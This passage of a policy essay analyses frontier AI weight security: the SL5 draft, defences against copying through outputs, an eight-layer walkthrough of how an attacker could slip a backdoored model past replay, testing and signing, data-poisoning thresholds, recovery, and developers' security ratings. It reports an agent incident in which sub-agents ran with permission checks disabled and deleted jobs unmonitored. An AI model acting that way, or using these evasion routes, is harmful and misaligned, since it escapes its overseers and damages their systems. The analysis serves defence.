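The two-person rule stops an employee who acts alone, but the most senior employees can change the rules. The draft lets a company's chief security officer or a site manager certify its protected rooms. A state that recruited that person could get a flawed room approved and perhaps passed in later inspections. An outside inspector would remove this weakness. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

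Developers have begun to add defences against copying through outputs. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security analyst's summary of the company's report, describes Anthropic's defences. Users see only a summary of the model's reasoning, and for one model, Claude Fable 5, a smaller model also shortens and rewrites the remarks Fable makes between tool uses. Anthropic tested the rewriting by fine-tuning other models on real transcripts. It clearly reduced their gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

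Anthropic counts a copying attack as successful from roughly 10,000 transcripts. A copier with 200 accounts needs only 50 from each, which looks like ordinary use. Attackers can also get in through suppliers. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained a key that gave them access to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. It closed the access within 90 minutes of finding out, but it found out from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

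Better defences on one route can also push attackers to another. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects attackers to have more incentive to steal its models' weights as customer checks and defences against copying make the models harder to exploit in other ways.

### Getting an altered model released

An altered model has to get past more layers than poisoned data does, and each layer relies on an assumption that a patient attacker can try to break. For example, he might try to add a backdoor during fine-tuning, the last stage of training.

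1. He hides malware in a software update, a dataset or a new server that staff bring into the isolated network. Inspection stops him only if the inspectors can recognise what he has hidden.
2. He reaches the fine-tuning system, which runs only signed code. This control assumes that reviewers notice malicious code before they sign it, and that the signed code has no flaw he can exploit.
3. He changes the weights during the run. The system then signs a record with the hash of the altered weights, because the record assumes that the machine writing it is honest.
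4. The developer replays a random sample of the training updates on other machines. Replay assumes that the sample includes an altered update and that he does not control those machines too.
5. Testers question the altered model. They will find the backdoor only if they happen to use the trigger or if their probes respond to it.
6. Approvers compare the hash of the release with those from the fine-tuning system and the testers. All three match. The comparison assumes that at least one of them dates from before the change.
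7. The hardware module signs the hash, on the assumption that the approvers had a sound basis for approving it.
8. The signature appears in the log, and staff wait a day before the serving machines load the file. The delay assumes that a bad release looks unexpected, but everyone expects this one.

The last three layers work correctly and contribute nothing. They would be useful if the attacker struck later.

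| When the attacker changes the model | What can still expose the change |
|---|---|
| Before the developer collects the data | Data screening, behavioural tests |
| During fine-tuning | Replay, behavioural tests |
| Between fine-tuning and testing | The fine-tuning system's record, behavioural tests |
| Between testing and signing | The fine-tuning system's record, the testers' hash |
| After signing | The signature check on the serving machines |

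Comparing hashes is far more reliable than searching for hidden behaviour, so an attacker does better to strike before the first trustworthy hash exists.

For a rough calculation, give the attacker a 0.05 chance of reaching the fine-tuning system unnoticed. If he alters ten updates and the developer replays 1 per cent of them, replay misses him with probability 0.9. Let the behavioural tests also miss with probability 0.9. Then

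P = 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.04

so everything after the break-in reduces the risk by only a fifth. Now suppose the developer replays the entire fine-tuning run on machines with separate administrators, and the attacker has a 0.1 chance of controlling those as well:

P = 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045

This is nine times better. Short fine-tuning runs are small enough to repeat in full, but long reinforcement learning runs may not be. The calculation also assumes that the attacker's changes are larger than the rounding differences between honest runs.

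### Layers that nobody has switched on

The table assumes that every layer is running everywhere. ai.rud.is recounts several examples from Anthropic's August report of controls that were not. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without the filters that block dangerous biological questions. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so one mistake removed both prevention and detection for eleven months. A later search of the surviving transcripts found no worrying misuse.

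In another case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks disabled. One deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm this because no monitoring covered the agents.

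Even where monitoring exists, it may cover only a sample. For one category of internal traffic, Anthropic's monitor read 0.2 per cent. If an intruder produced 100 harmful exchanges there, and the monitor sampled each independently, the chance that it would read at least one is

P = 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18

None of these incidents involved a state, but a state-level attacker would look for such gaps. A control that stops 99 per cent of attacks but runs on only nine machines in ten stops about 89 per cent of attacks on randomly chosen machines, and none by an attacker who knows which machines lack it and targets those.

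### Recovery after a successful attack

A developer that expects some attacks to succeed also needs a way to limit the damage. None of the 43 controls in the SL5 draft deals directly with recovery, although the government catalogue has a whole family of controls for it. After finding an altered model, staff would have to work in roughly this order:

1. One approver withdraws the model from the serving machines. An older model can take its place, but machines that refuse outdated versions need a new signed statement saying that this one is current.
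2. Staff remove the intruder and rebuild the affected systems from clean copies. If they replaced the keys first, he could misuse the new ones.
3. The root keyholders sign a new list that leaves out the compromised keys, and staff re-sign the models they still trust.
4. Staff find the last checkpoint from before the intrusion, compare it with its recorded hash, and repeat the training from there.

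The fourth step requires a checkpoint saved before the intrusion began. Half of the espionage intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025 had lasted at least 122 days, so a developer that deletes checkpoints after 90 days might have no clean one left. Keeping checkpoints longer leaves more copies for a thief to steal. The developer should rarely need these copies, so it can encrypt them, store them offline and divide the key among several people.

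Poisoned data is harder to undo because the documents are scattered through the training run. If 250 of them fall at random points, the first appears about 0.4 per cent of the way through on average, so nearly every checkpoint is affected. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant a backdoor, and the hundredth of the 250 would appear about 40 per cent of the way through. A developer who trusts that result could restart from there with cleaned data, though a more cautious one would retrain from the beginning.

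Either way, the developer first has to find the documents. Thiergart and colleagues want the developer to record which version of the screening software checked each item, so that staff can rescan old data when the software improves.

| Route | What the developer can do afterwards | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Weights copied over the network | Destroy the decryption key, if the thief has only the encrypted file | The loss of a readable copy |
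| Altered model | Revoke keys, restore a checkpoint, retrain | Answers and code that the model has already produced |
| Poisoned data | Remove the documents and retrain | The same, and months of computing |
| Recruited insider | Close accounts and replace keys | What the person remembers |
| Copying through outputs | Block the accounts | The rival's copy |

A developer cannot recall stolen weights, because a thief with a readable copy can run the model on his own machines without contacting anybody. Revoking a signing key, by contrast, works because the serving machines follow the developer's list of valid keys. The thief can duplicate the file in minutes, and even if he later agreed to delete it, no inspection could prove that he had kept no other copy. The file loses commercial value as better models appear, but it keeps any dangerous abilities it had when it was stolen.

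### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, RAND's standard for stopping criminal syndicates. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, as saying they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* report.

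Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair criticism of the exact rating, since outsiders can miss controls that a company keeps secret. But they can also miss weaknesses, so the true level could be higher or lower.

The objection matters less to the question of states, because Anthropic concedes in its August report that no leading developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of zero-days. According to ai.rud.is, the company designed its protections against criminals, activists and corporate spies, and left those two groups out of scope. The report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, and a rule that only approved programs may run. The public version omits caveats about six of the controls and does not identify which six.

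Anthropic's critics doubt that it meets even this narrower standard. Its policy includes corporate espionage teams among the attackers it must resist. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that these include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres Anthropic uses. Employees of a data centre's owner start much closer to the machines than ordinary corporate spies do.

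Less is public about the other leading developers. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) compared two of their published policies. Google DeepMind planned only RAND's security level 2 for models that could substantially help somebody cause mass casualties. OpenAI's policy committed it to no specific security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism much more likely. Both companies may have strengthened their plans since, and a published commitment does not show what a company has built.

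### The dispute over aiming for SL5

Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, argues that the US government should help pay for SL5 because the market will not. A company bears only part of the harm from weak security. If a foreign state plants a backdoor to use in a future war, the company loses no profit until the war starts. A developer that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that do not.

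His plan begins with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. A full-scale secure data centre would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own it, and private partners would help run it. Every three months, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. These exercises would test all the layers together against something close to a real state operation, which no commercial tester can offer.

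Nevo presents this as buying an option. The country would develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, so preparation alone would not slow AI research. The argument is strongest for chips and buildings, which nobody can produce at short notice. It is weaker for the data centre, because tens of billions of dollars is a lot to spend on an option the country might never use.

Activating SL5 would slow research, because every program in a weight enclave would need to be tested and signed before it could run. A researcher who now tries ten versions of an idea in an afternoon might manage one or two a day. Thiergart and colleagues would reduce this delay by letting AI models run experiments in confined areas outside the enclaves, without a full human review of the code. They have not settled how to vet foreign staff, or how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois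 allow.

Protection would also reduce openness, because a developer could not publish the weights of a protected model and, under the draft, would use such models mainly inside the company. Outside scientists would find it harder to test them for dangerous behaviour, just when the models were becoming able to do AI research by themselves. Cleared evaluators could do some of that testing inside the protected rooms, but there would be few of them.

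Sceptics, including some of the experts whom RAND consulted in 2024, doubt that these sacrifices would buy enough security. A developer has to keep the weights secret for as long as they matter, while a thief has to succeed only once. Even if excellent security held the chance of theft to 10 per cent a year, the chance over five years would be

P = 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how long a model needs protection. If the weights matter for one year, the same defences leave a 10 per cent risk, and a short delay could be very valuable to a developer with a small lead. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon might need protection for decades, and in that case the sceptics have the better argument. A developer could also aim for level 4, which covers only a state's standard operations. According to Zvi, Anthropic recommends that level for the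 industry.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the current path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems have automated AI research, the stage for which its supporters most want it. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, the earliest date in the SL5 draft. Activation might take six months, and a state that learned of the decision to activate would have a strong reason to strike before the new defences were ready. Moving a model into an enclave also cannot remove a backdoor that it already has.
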